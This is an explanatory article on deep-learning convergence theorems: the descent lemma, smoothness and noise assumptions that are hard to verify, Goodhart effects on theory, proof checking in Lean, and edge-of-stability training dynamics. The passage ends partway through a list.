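# Deep-learning optimisation theorems with assumptions that are hard to verify, and what they say about safety

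## What a convergence theorem for neural-network training says

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. A computer starts with random values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with data and changes the parameters slightly, many thousands of times. A convergence theorem is a proof that such a procedure approaches a stated goal if certain assumptions hold.

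The proofs are mostly sound, but real training runs often violate their assumptions, and nobody can check some of those assumptions. This is a problem for engineers who want to know whether a method will work. It also affects AI safety, where some arguments about trained systems assume that training converges. To judge such uses, one has to know what a typical theorem assumes and what it proves. The simplest one is short enough to prove in full.

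### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The loss, f(w), is a single number that measures the error of a network with parameters w on its training data. Usually it is an average over n training examples, f(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w), where fᵢ(w) is the error on example i. The gradient, ∇f(w), is a list with one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, and the length of the list as a vector, ‖∇f(w)‖, measures how steep the slope is. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

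w′ = w − α∇f(w)

The tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (Schmidt, 2026) traces the method to Cauchy in 1847. The number α is the learning rate, which optimisation papers also call the step size.

A network with two weights can illustrate gradient descent. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its task is to turn the input 1 into the output 1. With a squared error, the loss is f = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). A step with step size α = 0.1 leads to (0.55, 1.025), where the loss is about 0.095. A step with α = 4 goes in the same direction but overshoots, landing at (2.5, 2), where the loss is 8.

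For a large dataset, computing the exact gradient is slow because every step needs a pass over all the examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or on a small random batch. With one example, the update is w′ = w − α∇fᵢ(w). Schmidt points out that, for a dataset of a billion examples, such a step takes a billionth of the computation. SGD and its variants, such as the optimiser Adam, train nearly all modern networks.

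### Convexity, smoothness and gradient noise

Convexity is the most powerful of the common assumptions. A loss is convex if it never dips below any of its tangent planes:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) for all w and v

The last term is the change in loss that the gradient at w predicts for a move to v. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the inequality becomes f(v) ≥ f(w) for every v, so w is a global minimum. Minimising a convex loss therefore only requires finding a stationary point. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally don't. The two-weight network's loss is not convex, since it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though the point is a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions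 and rises in others.

Without convexity, most theorems fall back on smoothness. A loss is L-smooth if

‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v

The smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point. The larger L is, the shorter the distance over which the gradient at one point is sure to approximate the gradient nearby.

SGD needs one more condition, on the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data. If the computer picks examples uniformly at random, the noise averages out to zero, and statisticians call the batch gradient unbiased. Its spread is another matter. The usual assumption is that one fixed number σ² caps the variance everywhere:

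E‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ σ² for all w

where E stands for the average over the random choice of example. Patel, Zhang and Tian (2021), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the most common set of assumptions for SGD as these two (smoothness and bounded variance), together with an unbiased gradient and a loss that has a lower limit.

### The descent lemma

Smoothness alone is enough to prove that gradient descent makes progress. The argument below follows the one in a recent textbook, Ye (2026), *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*. Move in a straight line from w to v. The loss changes by the slope accumulated along the way:

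f(v) − f(w) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(w + t(v − w))ᵀ(v − w) dt

If the gradient kept its starting value, the right-hand side would be exactly ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w). The gradient does change, but a fraction t of the way along, the distance covered is t‖v − w‖, and smoothness limits the change to Lt‖v − w‖. The total error is therefore at most L‖v − w‖² ∫₀¹ t dt, which is (L/2)‖v − w‖². Hence

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖²

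Now let v be the point that gradient descent moves to, w′ = w − α∇f(w). The middle term becomes −α‖∇f(w)‖² and the last becomes (α²L/2)‖∇f(w)‖². Together they give

f(w′) ≤ f(w) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

Optimisation researchers call both this inequality and the one before it the "descent lemma". The benefit of a step is proportional to α, and the possible damage is proportional to α². For any learning rate below 2/L, the benefit is larger than the damage, so the loss must fall unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

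What remains is bookkeeping. The loss starts at some value f₀ and cannot go below its lowest possible value f*, so all the drops in a run add up to at most f₀ − f*. After T steps at α = 1/L,

(1/2L) Σ ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ f₀ − f*

and because the smallest of T numbers is no larger than their average,

min ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T

This is a complete convergence theorem. At least one of the T points in the run has a squared gradient no larger than the right-hand side. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and Ye says many regard this as the best available result for general smooth non-convex problems.

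The theorem's practical worth depends on L. Suppose f₀ − f* = 10 and the run lasts T = 1,000,000 steps. A difference of 10 is realistic because a language model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 word fragments starts with a loss of about 10.8, and its loss cannot fall below zero. If L = 100, the smallest squared gradient norm during the run is at most 2 × 100 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.002, so the gradient norm gets down to about 0.045 or lower. If L = 1,000,000, the bound is 20, which allows a gradient norm of about 4.5.

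The second figure, 4.5, gives almost no information. Engineers often shorten, or "clip", any gradient longer than a set threshold, and Schmidt gives an example with a threshold of 1.0. Under a bound of 4.5, every gradient in the run could be more than four times that length. Reducing the bound to 0.045 would take ten billion steps, each with a learning rate of one millionth. The larger L is plausible, since *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) reports measured values between a thousand and a million in many training runs.

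With SGD the guarantee gets weaker. A noisy step is longer, on average, than a clean one, and the extra length shows up as an extra term in the lemma:

E f(w′) ≤ f(w) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w)‖² + (α²L/2)σ²

Summing over T steps, with α no larger than 1/L, gives

average of E‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(αT) + αLσ²

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. If L is still 100 and the noise variance is at most 1, the second term equals 1 at α = 1/L, so the bound on the gradient norm never drops below 1, however long the run. A smaller learning rate lowers this floor but slows convergence. For a million steps, the best constant learning rate is α ≈ 0.00045, which gives a bound of about 0.3, compared with 0.045 for the noiseless method. Making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many for noiseless gradient descent.

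The classical solution, from Robbins and Monro in 1951, is to shrink the learning rate during training, slowly enough that the rates sum to infinity but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Ye proves that, with this schedule, a weighted average of the squared gradients tends to zero.

### Why the assumptions are hard to verify

Convexity, smoothness and bounded noise are claims about every point in parameter space. A run of a million steps visits only a million points in a space that may have billions of dimensions, so it can show that such a claim is false but not that it is true. Suppose a theorem assumes a smoothness constant of L = 100, meaning that the gradient changes between any two points by at most 100 times the distance between them. A ratio of 500 between two visited points would disprove the assumption, but even if the ratio stays under 100 for the whole run, it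 may be far larger a short way off the path.

Tran and colleagues say that computing the global smoothness constant of a real network's loss is infeasible, so they measure this ratio along the trajectory instead. They test convexity in a similar way, by computing f(w) − f(v) − ∇f(w)ᵀ(w − v) for pairs of points. This quantity is never positive for a convex loss, so one positive value proves that the loss is not convex, but negative values, however many, cannot prove that it is.

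For many networks, no finite L exists. In the two-weight network, the slope in the w₁ direction changes at the rate w₂², so L must be at least 100 when w₂ = 10 and at least a million when w₂ = 1,000, and this minimum grows without limit as w₂ grows. Patel and colleagues prove the same for a chain of four weights that ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Their training data consist of two equally likely examples. They fix the first two weights at 1 and −1 and let the other two grow together. The ratio that L is supposed to bound then grows without limit. So does the noise variance, which is at least 6.25 million when the last two weights are 100.

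Training may still work on such networks. *The duality structure gradient descent algorithm* (2017) gives another tiny example, with a single hidden unit, to which theorems of the 1/L kind do not apply. It adds that constant learning rates may work perfectly well there in practice, though there is no proof that they do.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Ye calls global smoothness a "mild" assumption that most deep-learning problems satisfy, while Schmidt states that L = ∞ for neural networks. The two positions are closer than they look, because Ye allows the assumption to cover only a bounded region of interest, and a network built from smooth functions does have a finite L inside a bounded region. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) similarly notes that if the parameters stay bounded throughout, gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate converges,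 though not necessarily fast.

This repair is legitimate, but engineers have to choose the learning rate before a run starts, and nobody knows which region the run will stay in until it ends. The L of a large region may also be so high that the theorem gives a bound like the 4.5 above.

Gradient noise raises a similar difficulty even for models much simpler than neural networks. Patel and colleagues show that in a linear regression with one parameter θ, whose best value is θ*, the noise variance is (θ − θ*)² + 1. This variance grows without limit as θ moves away from θ*, which violates the standard assumption that it is bounded.

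Even at a single point, the variance may be impossible to estimate reliably, because rare events can dominate it. If one batch in a million produces noise of length 10,000, such batches add 100 to the variance, yet a sample of 100,000 batches has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. If extreme values are common enough (that is, if the noise has sufficiently heavy tails), the true variance is infinite, but the variance of any finite sample is still finite.

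The lowest possible loss, f*, is also unknown, but this is the least serious of the unknowns. The usual losses are never negative, so replacing f* with zero makes the bound somewhat looser but keeps it true.

### Assumptions to enforce, to refute or to take on trust

The designer can ensure that some conditions hold. Squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for language models) cannot be negative, so choosing either guarantees that the loss has a lower limit. Drawing each example independently and uniformly makes the gradient estimate unbiased, but much training code shuffles the data once and goes through it in order, which does not quite match the theorem.

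Gradient clipping rescales every gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ, so no batch can move the parameters by more than ατ. As Schmidt notes, clipping also introduces bias, meaning that the clipped gradients no longer average out to the true gradient. The proof then shows convergence only to a region around the solution.

A backtracking line search partly solves the problem of not knowing L. The algorithm tries a step, checks whether the loss fell by the required amount, and cuts the learning rate if it did not. The user need not know L in advance, but a suitable L must still exist on the region where the loss is no higher than at the start. Large training runs rarely use this method, according to *Optimization for deep learning*.

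Other assumptions are outside the designer's control, but are definite enough that a single run could contradict them. Examples are "the loss is convex", "L is 100" and "the noise variance never exceeds 1". Even a run that doesn't contradict such an assumption tests it to some extent.

Theorems usually assume only that *some* finite L or *some* finite σ² exists, and these weak-sounding assumptions are the hardest to test. No measurement can refute them, since any finite list of measured ratios has a largest member and so is compatible with some L. A designer cannot enforce them without changing the network or confining its parameters. A proof can refute them, as Patel and colleagues showed for their small networks, but the theorem then does not apply to those networks. For a large model with heavy-tailed noise, a user of the theorem accepts without verification that a finite σ² exists.

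One response is to weaken the assumptions. Patel and colleagues replace the single global L with a separate constant for every bounded region, a condition that deep networks built from smooth functions satisfy, and they let the noise grow with the parameters. They prove that, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, either SGD converges to a stationary point or its parameters diverge to infinity. They give no convergence rate and explain that none is possible for such a broad class of problems. To show that the loss settles even when the parameters diverge, they need a further assumption, which they admit has no simple interpretation that they know of. The assumptions are now believable for real networks, but an engineer can no longer use the conclusion to predict how long training will take or whether it will succeed.

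### What the conclusion covers

Even when every assumption holds, the basic theorem guarantees only that the gradient is small at some point in the run. That point may not be the last one, which engineers usually keep, and it may not have a low loss, as the saddle at (0, 0) shows.

A small gradient implies a low training loss only under a further assumption, such as convexity or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The latter requires ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*) for some positive μ, which rules out points where the gradient is small but the loss is far above its minimum, f*. Both assumptions again concern regions of parameter space that no training run explores in full.

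Successful training need not settle at a stationary point, either. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes runs in which the learning rate is too large for gradient descent to settle at a stationary point, yet the training loss still falls in the long run, with ups and downs on the way. The loss, which engineers care about, can therefore improve even when the gradient, which the theorem concerns, does not approach zero.

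The theorem does not determine how the model behaves on inputs outside its training data. Suppose a model computes wx + b and is trained on one example, where the input 1 should give the output 1. The squared error is convex and smooth, there is no gradient noise, and gradient descent provably reaches zero loss. Both w = 1, b = 0 and w = 0, b = 1 give zero loss, but on the input 5 the first model outputs 5 and the second outputs 1.

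## Why a proof can stop being a good sign of understanding

A convergence theorem with doubtful assumptions may still be a sign that researchers understand a training method. To find the proof, someone had to work out what helps or hurts the method, and some of that knowledge may carry over to real networks. But when proofs bring rewards, some people pursue them for the rewards, and a proof then becomes weaker evidence of understanding.

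This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits to Strathern in 1997. Applied to convergence theorems, the argument runs as follows:

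1. Researchers want to know how real training runs behave, including runs that nobody has tried yet.
2. Such knowledge is hard to measure directly, so they use a proxy: whether a paper contains a convergence theorem.
3. Reviewers can check a proof more easily than a claim to understand something, so a paper with a theorem is easier to publish.
4. Authors who need a theorem choose assumptions under which they can prove one.
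5. Theorems multiply, but more and more of them owe their existence to the choice of assumptions, and "proved" becomes a weaker sign of "works".

None of these steps requires anyone to be dishonest. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, so extending his argument to theorems needs its own evidence, especially for steps 3 and 4.

### Which Goodhart effect it would be

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count something as a Goodhart effect only if optimisation itself causes the link between goal and proxy to collapse. Their "cobra effect" fits theorems best. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to kill. The authorities had assumed that hunting was the only way to produce a dead cobra. The similar oversight with theorems is that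 researchers can produce more of them through their choice of assumptions. When optimisation researchers worked mostly on convex problems such as logistic regression, the standard assumptions were roughly true, and a new theorem usually meant new knowledge about a method. Researchers who can choose their assumptions freely can prove a theorem without gaining that knowledge.

A milder effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, occurs even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its authors' understanding and the convenience of their assumptions, and that these are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A paper that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, only one point above the mean in understanding. High-scoring papers still show more understanding on average than the rest, so the score is a weaker proxy but keeps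 some value.

The link between proofs and understanding could also have weakened without pressure to publish. Schmidt recalls that theory and practice seemed to be coming together in 2015, when versions of SGD with good theory were achieving state-of-the-art results. Those results came from models with fixed features, where training only sets the weight given to each one. Then neural networks, which learn their own features, took over. The gap between theory and practice may exist because theorists haven't caught up with that change.

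### AdamW and its reviewers

The most direct evidence for step 3 concerns AdamW, a small change to the optimiser Adam. Engineers often try to keep a network's weights small because this can improve performance on new data. L2 regularisation does this by adding a penalty proportional to the squared weights to the loss, while weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The two methods are equivalent in SGD if the constants match, but not in Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by a running measure of that entry's usual size. If two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, the penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times faster than the first. AdamW applies the decay separately from this division, so both shrink at the same rate.

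Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, reported a 15 per cent relative improvement in test error on image-recognition tasks. They also proved that no L2 penalty can reproduce weight decay in methods like Adam, but the paper contains no proof that AdamW converges.

According to Schmidt, reviewers rejected Loshchilov and Hutter's paper three times. Schmidt's slides quote the final meta-review, the summary that accompanies a decision, which described earlier versions as having "suffered from a lack of theoretical justification". The published version includes a section of theoretical justification, which Loshchilov and Hutter credit to Laurence Aitchison, who supplied it after they had posted a preliminary version. Aitchison treats training as tracking a moving target and assumes that the best value of each weight drifts slowly towards zero. Weight decay then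 follows, but much of that conclusion is already in the assumption. The framework does explain why Adam's division should not apply to the decay.

This is good evidence that reviewers wanted theory, but weaker evidence for the rest of the story. They asked for a justification, not a convergence theorem. The meta-review's first reason for accepting the paper is that many other groups had validated AdamW, and it mentions the explanations second. A quotation in an earlier version of Schmidt's slides gives theory more of the credit, saying the rejections continued "until we found the theoretical motivation". But the meta-review is the better source for what the reviewers thought, and by its account experiments persuaded them in the end.

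A contrast from the same period supports step 3 more strongly. *AdamW and Super-convergence is now the fastest way to train neural nets* (2018) reports that a paper that claimed to repair Adam's flawed convergence proof won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, when only one software framework had implemented AdamW's correction.

### How methods spread without proofs

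TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main software libraries for deep learning, already included AdamW by the time the paper came out. Schmidt lists it among works that are "changing the world" although the "proof is missing". The others are Adam, which began as a course project; cosine annealing, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve and was inspired by the movement of plant roots; and Muon, which came out of an online contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Schmidt contrasts these with some theoretical results, such as provably optimal multi-step methods, that are "amazing" but have had little effect on practice. Ye likewise observes that engineers usually pick Adam or AdamW without looking closely at convergence guarantees, and worry more about other parts of the training set-up.

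So if publication distorts theory, it mainly harms people who read a theorem as evidence about real training. Engineers are less affected because they ignore most of the theory.

Some researchers in the field support step 4. Tran and colleagues write that theorists often choose assumptions by "a rough combination of intuitive match to practice and analytical convenience". Davis, in *Detailed Research Statement*, complains that theoretically justified advice often applies only in situations that are rare in practice. Some guarantees require networks far wider than anyone uses, and some recommended learning rates are too small, or batches too large, to perform well. But the statement also describes Davis's own proof that SGD converges to stationary points on virtually any neural network. In exchange for this generality, the theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

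Zhang's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Optimization Theory and Machine Learning Practice*, gives the best description of step 5. For most problems within the current framework, theorists have proved how fast some method is and that no method can be much faster, so by the field's own measure the problems "seem solved". Yet the theory has produced hardly any algorithms that are faster in practice than the ones engineers find themselves.

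Even a theorem with acceptable assumptions can be poor evidence for the explanation that comes with it. Muon rescales the gradient of each weight matrix so that the update is equally strong in all of the matrix's independent directions. A popular geometric explanation is that Muon takes the steepest path downhill if one measures distance by how far a matrix can stretch a vector. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser called Kaon that has no coherent geometry of this kind, but matches Muon's performance and keeps the classical convergence guarantees. Having such a guarantee is therefore not a reason to favour the geometric explanation.

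Experiments are not a safe alternative, because a good result in one's own experiment is also a proxy, and authors can get one by tuning. Schmidt also notes a "huge literature" of methods that work only in the papers that introduce them. A 2020 benchmark found that newer optimisers did not consistently beat Adam, and a 2025 comparison found that their speed-ups were smaller than claimed and shrank as models grew.

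### Four levels of learning-rate theory

Schmidt sorts theories of the learning rate into four levels, according to how much they take into account. A loss with two parameters shows most of the differences:

f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The curvature is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, so L = 100. A step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100α and y by 1 − α.

On level 1, the theorist considers a single step and knows only L. By the descent lemma, any learning rate below 2/L = 0.02 is safe, and 1/L = 0.01 is best. At 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 per cent per step.

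Level 2 allows for curvature that varies, or considers several steps together. The example above has the same curvature everywhere, but in logistic regression the curvature falls as the model improves. Once the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to every correct label, training can take steps about 25 times as long as the worst-case curvature allows.

Level 3 also uses the direction and size of the current gradient. At the point (0, 1), the gradient points along the y-axis, and the curvature in that direction is 1, so a learning rate of 1, a hundred times the level-1 optimum, reaches the minimum in one step.

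On level 4, the goal is the lowest loss at the end of the run, and individual steps are allowed to raise it. Suppose a run starts at (1, 1), where the loss is 50.5, and takes 24 steps at 2.1/L, just above the safe limit. Every step raises the loss, which reaches about 4,850. One more step, at 1/L, removes the whole error in x, and the loss falls to about 0.18. With all 25 steps at 1/L, the loss would have ended at about 0.30, because smaller steps make less progress along y.

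Schmidt thinks most theory is on level 1 and some is on level 2, while practice is on level 4, where engineers try many settings and keep the one that gives the best final result. He says a learning rate of 1/L works "terribly" in practice.

We would expect this from step 4, since level-1 proofs are the easiest. But it is a specialist's impression, not a count of papers, and the fact that any science starts with its simplest case could also explain it. Theorists have also tried to go beyond level 1. For convex losses, they have proved that repeating cycles of short and very long steps, some as long as 12/L, beat a constant learning rate. Schmidt calls this impressive but says it does not work well in practice, because the step lengths don't depend on local curvature or the direction of the gradient.

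### The case for idealised theory

Schmidt recounts that the optimisation theorist Dimitri Bertsekas described two cultures in the field. In one, convergence analysis is a branch of mathematics, and researchers value general statements and elegant proofs. In the other, researchers think only experiments can establish how an algorithm performs on a given class of problems, so they see little reason to analyse the convergence of an algorithm that looks promising. On the first view, the Goodhart argument fails at step 2, because the theorem is the goal and not a proxy for anything. That is a fair defence of a paper that offers its theorem as mathematics, but not of one that offers it as a reason to train networks in a particular way. Bertsekas thought the balance between theory and practice in nonlinear programming was "delicate, subjective, and problem dependent", a remark Recht (2016) quoted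 at the end of a conference talk.

Other replies appeal to history. Yann LeCun, answering a talk that had compared machine learning to alchemy, pointed out that the telescope came before optical theory and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Wright (2024), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, expects theory and practice to drive each other, "often with lags and gaps". These are good reasons not to distrust a method just because it lacks a proof, but they are less help in deciding whether a particular proof applies to the method people actually use.

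Schmidt has a more specific defence, which is that simple descent arguments explain choices engineers really face. The descent lemma for SGD promises a lower loss on average only if

α < (2/L) · 1/(1 + σ²/(B‖∇f(w)‖²))

where B is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the noise variance for a single example. Suppose the noise variance is 1,000 times the squared gradient. Going from one example to 100 raises the permitted learning rate about 91-fold. Going from 100 to 10,000 raises it only another tenfold, because by then the limit 2/L has taken over. Engineers had found the first half of this by experiment, as a rule that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. The inequality explains the rule and also why it stops working. Schmidt adds that recent experiments on the most economical batch size have rediscovered what the theory already implied.

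This is a real success, but it supports the argument more than the theorem. Schmidt deliberately left convergence rates out of the tutorial. Nobody knows L or σ² during a run, so the inequality shows how quantities trade off but guarantees nothing. Schmidt also concedes that theorists should have predicted the need for normalisation, the now-standard rescaling of signals inside a network, before engineers discovered it, and proposes the demanding standard that the "ultimate test of theory is whether it affects practice".

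Ben Recht thinks the field fails that test. Schmidt quotes him as "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". Others Schmidt asked were milder. James Martens considers the theory "still a bit relevant", mainly because it distinguishes the phase of training dominated by the gradient from the phase dominated by noise.

Recht's scepticism goes back at least to 2016, when he co-authored *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. A 2026 post about the paper on the forum LessWrong was called *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The paper's experiments showed that standard networks could memorise images with random labels. On a small image dataset, this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true labels. Theorists had hoped to explain performance on new data by showing that trainable networks are simple in some sense, but a network that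 can memorise random labels is not simple in the sense they needed. The experiments also undermined a bound that Recht himself had helped to prove. The paper was aimed at the theory of generalisation, but its experiments matter for convergence too, because training succeeded equally well whether or not there was anything to learn.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter defended theory by comparing it to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then treated stars as ideal radiators, understood the hydrogen atom almost exactly, and had limiting cases such as Newtonian mechanics, but none of these explained the Sun. The commenter argued that it would have been a mistake to conclude that physics was on the wrong track, because the pieces had to accumulate before they explained much.

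The poster replied that the comparison makes deep-learning theory look better than it is. By the 1930s physicists knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of its energy source, since four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than the helium nucleus they can form. The poster thinks deep-learning theory has only rudimentary counterparts to this knowledge. A closer parallel is Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Sun and the Earth were about 20 million years old, which biologists considered far too young. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or nuclear energy, and more work on the same assumptions would not have corrected his answer.

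The poster was criticising classical learning theory and its main academic successor, "learning mechanics", but was not arguing for less theory. Learning mechanics is a physics-like account of training, described in *thoughts on learning mechanics*, and the poster found it unambitious. Days later, after more reading and a conversation with the commenter, the poster reported being slightly more positive, at least about one line of work. The two sides were therefore closer than the title suggests, and Kelvin's example is useful to both. His mistake was not idealising, and a conflict with evidence from outside physics exposed his false assumption.

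### What a proof checker can and cannot confirm

A flawed proof is one way theory can go wrong, and software can now rule it out. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In ICML's *Tutorials*, a list of teaching sessions at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rémy Degenne and Wenda Li note that AI agents can write proofs of machine-learning theorems, and present Lean as the way to be confident that those proofs are correct.

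Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In a formal version of the descent lemma, "f is L-smooth" is an input, and Lean doesn't check whether it holds for an actual network. For example, the loss of the two-weight network from the previous section is not L-smooth for any finite L. Lean would still accept a proof of the statement "if this loss is 100-smooth, gradient descent trains the network perfectly in one step", because a false assumption implies anything. Real papers don't make claims this absurd, but Lean doesn't check whether their assumptions hold either.

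Formal proofs do have one advantage here. Authors must state every assumption, so a reader knows exactly what to test.

AI-written proofs could make the Goodhart problem worse because they take little effort to produce. When a proof took an expert months, the expert had time to notice that an assumption was absurd, and the effort was a sign that somebody took the question seriously. An AI agent can try one set of assumptions after another until a proof goes through, so producing a proof becomes much easier than gaining the understanding it was meant to show.

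The opposite could also happen. If anyone can produce a theorem within hours, reviewers may be less impressed by one and ask for evidence about its assumptions instead. The same agents can look for counterexamples, or prove that a given network violates an assumption, which Patel and colleagues had to do by hand. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on what reviewers reward.

### What each reading predicts

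We would expect false assumptions from both Goodhart's law and ordinary scientific idealisation, so finding them doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations differ in what we should expect to happen afterwards.

On the Goodhart reading, an assumption is popular because it makes proofs possible. If this is right, we would expect the assumption to stay popular even after measurements contradict it. Methods with better proven convergence rates would not, in general, train networks faster. Finding an error in a well-known proof would lead to many new papers but change little about how engineers work. The gap between theory and practice would be smallest where false assumptions have bad consequences for somebody, for example because users rely on the guarantee.

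If the theorems are ordinary idealisations, they should be useful in the way Newtonian mechanics is. Even with a false assumption, a theorem should yield numbers or curves that match training runs the theorist had not seen, and a less false assumption should improve the match. Theorists should be able to tell in advance roughly where an assumption will fail. They should also drop assumptions that keep giving wrong answers, as physicists eventually dropped Kelvin's.

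Both readings could be right, about different theorems. The best way to tell which applies is to derive a prediction from an assumption known to be false and test that prediction on a real network. The prediction is more likely to hold if the assumption is a good idealisation than if it is merely convenient.

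## The smoothness assumption and the learning rates used in practice

The descent lemma promises a lower loss after every step only if the learning rate α is below 2/L, where L is the smoothness constant. On some functions even a slight breach of this limit ruins a run. The parabola f(x) = 50x² has curvature 100 everywhere, so L = 100 and the limit is 0.02. Its gradient is 100x, and at a learning rate of 0.021 a step gives

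x′ = x − 0.021 × 100x = −1.1x

Each step jumps across the minimum at zero and lands 10 per cent further away on the other side. After fifty steps from x = 1, the distance from zero is about 117 and the loss is nearly 14,000 times its starting value. At a learning rate of 0.019, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and fifty steps bring x to about 0.005.

A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the sharpness is the largest curvature at the current parameters. Near any point, a smooth loss is nearly quadratic. If the sharpness there exceeds 2/α, gradient descent on the matching quadratic would swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, moving further each time, as on the parabola. Measurements have found successful runs with sharpness above 2/α, although the quadratic approximation suggests that every successful run would stay below it.

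### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, which removes gradient noise, and measured the sharpness during training. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, which learned to classify 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below 600. They call this rise "progressive sharpening".

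At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the sharpness is 200, and the sharpness rose above it during the run. The parameters then began to swing along the sharpest direction. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to stop the loss from falling, but then the loss spiked. A quadratic would have diverged from there, but the network recovered. Its loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the "edge of stability".

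The learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. In one run, Cohen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven network designs with two different losses, and in a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text. But sharpness rises less in networks that are very wide, shallow or trained on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy loss it usually drops at the end of training. Nobody has a full explanation of progressive sharpening.

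A tiny learning rate can stay below the limit, but training then takes many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, an image-recognition network, with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A constant learning rate would have to be less than 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, to stay below the limit throughout, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

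### How a run recovers from steps that are too long

The two-weight network from the first section, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², is simple enough to show the recovery exactly. Let r be its error, w₁w₂ − 1. The loss is zero wherever r = 0, and the sharpness at such a point is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1). A step of gradient descent changes w₁ by −αrw₂ and w₂ by −αrw₁, and some algebra gives

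w₁′² − w₂′² = (1 − α²r²)(w₁² − w₂²)

As long as αr is small, every step with a non-zero error brings the two squares closer together. Among the points where w₁w₂ = 1, sharpness is lower when the squares are closer.

Suppose a run starts at (10, 0.11), where the sharpness is about 100, with the learning rate of 0.021 that made the run on the parabola diverge. At first the error again changes sign and grows by 10 per cent at every step, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to about 6 by step 44. By then, however, the swings have lowered the sharpness to about 95, which is 2/0.021. The swings then shrink but keep lowering the sharpness, and the run settles at a minimum where the sharpness is about 90. After 100 steps the loss is about 0.0001.

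Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the effect for networks in general. The key is to keep one more term in the approximation of the gradient than the usual analysis does. Let w̄ be the centre of the swings, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along u, and S the sharpness. Then

∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term produces ordinary descent. The second produces the swings, and it changes sign whenever x does. The third points towards higher sharpness whatever the sign of x, because x² is never negative, so a step against the gradient always includes a push towards lower sharpness. This leads to a cycle:

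1. Ordinary descent raises the sharpness past 2/α.
2. The swings along u grow.
3. The push towards lower sharpness grows with x², so it quadruples whenever the swings double, and it soon outweighs the rise.
4. The sharpness falls below 2/α, the swings shrink, and ordinary descent starts to raise the sharpness again.

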